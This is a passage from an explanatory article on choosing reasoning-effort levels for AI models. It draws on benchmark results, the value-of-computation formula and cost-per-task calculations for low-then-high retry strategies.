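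A model can miss facts that are in the image it was given. On *An Exam for Active Observers*, a visual test, spending nearly a hundred times as much raised GPT-5.5's score only from 2.4% to 10.6%, while three people averaged 96.1%. With no reasoning, GPT-5.5 solved exactly as many tasks as it did when the researchers removed the image. On tasks about spotting the differences between two pictures, it missed every real difference at medium effort and above, because it nearly always answered that there weren't any.

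Letting the models write and run image-processing code helped much more than extra reasoning. With code, GPT-5.5 solved 37.6% of the tasks, and Claude Fable 5 solved 50.6%, up from 3.5% without it. But the agents often accepted incorrect output from their image-processing code. In one maze, the code classified a shadowed hedge as a path, and the agent submitted that route.

*CaveBench* gives a model seven images from inside a piece of apparatus and asks what somebody outside did to it at each of six steps. Higher effort helped GPT-6.1 Sol on this test but hurt Gemini 3.8 Flash, which was much weaker to begin with. Both models had the same images and the same explanation of the apparatus, so neither lacked information in the prompt. *CaveBench* suggests that greater effort may make a model attend to more details without ensuring that it interprets them correctly. That would explain why the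 stronger model gained and the weaker one lost, since long reasoning from a misread image mostly builds on the mistake.

Even GPT-6.1 Sol didn't improve on every task. Its correct answers rose from four out of ten to all ten on a set of swinging pendulums, but fell from seven to five on an apparatus that shows stress as patterns of light. The rise is too large to attribute to chance, but the drop could easily be chance.

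### The value of a computation

Around 1990, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald worked out how a program should decide whether to keep thinking. On their account, a computation is worth the improvement you expect in your decision, minus what the computation costs:

value = E[U(a′)] − E[U(a)] − C

Here, a is the action you would take now, a′ is the action you would take after the computation, U is how well an action turns out, E is the average you expect, and C is the time and money the computation takes. The first section's rule for continuing a chain of thought is a special case where only a right answer counts.

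In the lease example, the model expects to score 0.2 if it decides immediately and 0.4 if the longer run decides, so the run is worthwhile if the penalty for the extra reasoning is less than 0.2. Suppose instead that the model's credence that the lease permits notice is already 0.9, and it expects further reasoning to move that credence to either 0.95 or 0.8. The reasoning may well improve its credence, but it has no value for this decision because the model will send the notice in both cases.

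The same calculation can be done in dollars. On software tasks that GPT-5.6-sol solved at every setting, Sun and colleagues found that a run cost $0.27 on average at low effort and $1.24 at extra-high, a difference of $0.97. Suppose a working fix is worth $20 to you. In the original test, extra-high effort raised the success rate by 15.9 points, which is worth 0.159 × $20 = $3.18, or $2.21 after subtracting the added cost. In the corrected test, it didn't raise the success rate, so you would lose an average of $0.97 per task. If nobody has fixed your bug before, the corrected test is the better guide.

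These figures leave out the time you spend waiting. Sun and colleagues valued that time at $33.54 an hour, the average American wage, which raised the cost of an extra-high run from $1.24 to $4.62. The higher figure assumes that you sit and watch. If you do something else while the agent works, the cost is lower, and an agent that runs overnight may take almost none of your time.

Calculating the value of more effort one step at a time can also make you stop too soon. GPT-5.6-sol solved 68 terminal tasks at both low and medium effort, and 76 at high effort. Some of that gain may be luck, but a rule that stopped at the first level without a gain would never have tried high effort.

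### Choosing in advance or after a failure

Using the formula requires predicting how much extra effort would improve the result, and one option is to ask the model itself. Sun and colleagues showed models the description of a task and asked them to choose the lowest effort level at which they believed they could solve it. Each choice cost less than half a cent, but the choices gave no consistent advantage over assigning levels at random.

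To choose the right setting, a model has to predict how much difference extra effort will make, as well as how hard the task is. If it would fail at every setting, the lowest one is the best choice. This prediction may be easier partway through the work, when the agent has seen the files and has evidence of what has gone wrong, but the experiment tested only choices made before the work began. Models already adjust their effort somewhat within a setting. OpenAI says its models use fewer tokens on simple tasks and think harder on complex ones.

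Sun and colleagues also tried starting every task at the lowest reasoning level and rerunning it at the highest only if the first attempt failed a check. On Terminal-Bench, this raised GPT-5.6-sol's success rate from 83.0% with extra-high effort alone to 88.6% and cut the cost by 17.4%. Costs fell for four of the eight models but rose for the other four, including by 88% for DeepSeek V4 Flash, because so many of their first attempts failed and had to be rerun.

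The higher success rate is less impressive than it looks. The team calculated it from runs it already had, counting a task as solved if either run solved it, so starting low could never do worse than the highest setting alone. It also gave the agent two attempts instead of one. For a fairer comparison, the team used the DeepSWE runs to work out what would happen if every approach got a second attempt after a failure:

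| Model | Low, then low | Low, then extra-high | Extra-high, then extra-high |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 2.8% ($0.03) | 57.1% ($0.31) | 70.6% ($0.43) |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 34.7% ($0.61) | 64.6% ($1.69) | 72.0% ($2.38) |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59.6% ($1.69) | 76.8% ($3.80) | 79.9% ($6.04) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.8% ($3.81) | 59.0% ($10.99) | 64.2% ($17.61) |

Using extra-high effort for both attempts always solved the most tasks, so starting low saves money but doesn't improve results. Whether to start low depends on whether the extra computation is worth its price. With GPT-5.6-sol, using extra-high effort on the first attempt too raises the success rate by 3.1 percentage points and adds $2.24 per task, or about $72 for each additional task solved. With GPT-5.6-luna, each additional solved task costs about 87 cents. Somebody who values a solved task at $20 should therefore start low with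 GPT-5.6-sol but go straight to extra-high with GPT-5.6-luna.

All these figures assume a verifier that is always right. For the AIME and GPQA, the verifier was the answer key, and anyone who has the answer key doesn't need the model. Software is more promising because good tests can exist before the fix. But if a wrong fix passes the tests, the problem is never retried at the higher setting. The agent's own approval is a poor substitute for tests, as the DNA task showed.

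When a tenant asks a question about a lease, there is no test to show whether the quick answer is wrong, so the model or its user has to choose the effort setting in advance. The best available guide is how much each setting has helped that model on similar questions with known answers.
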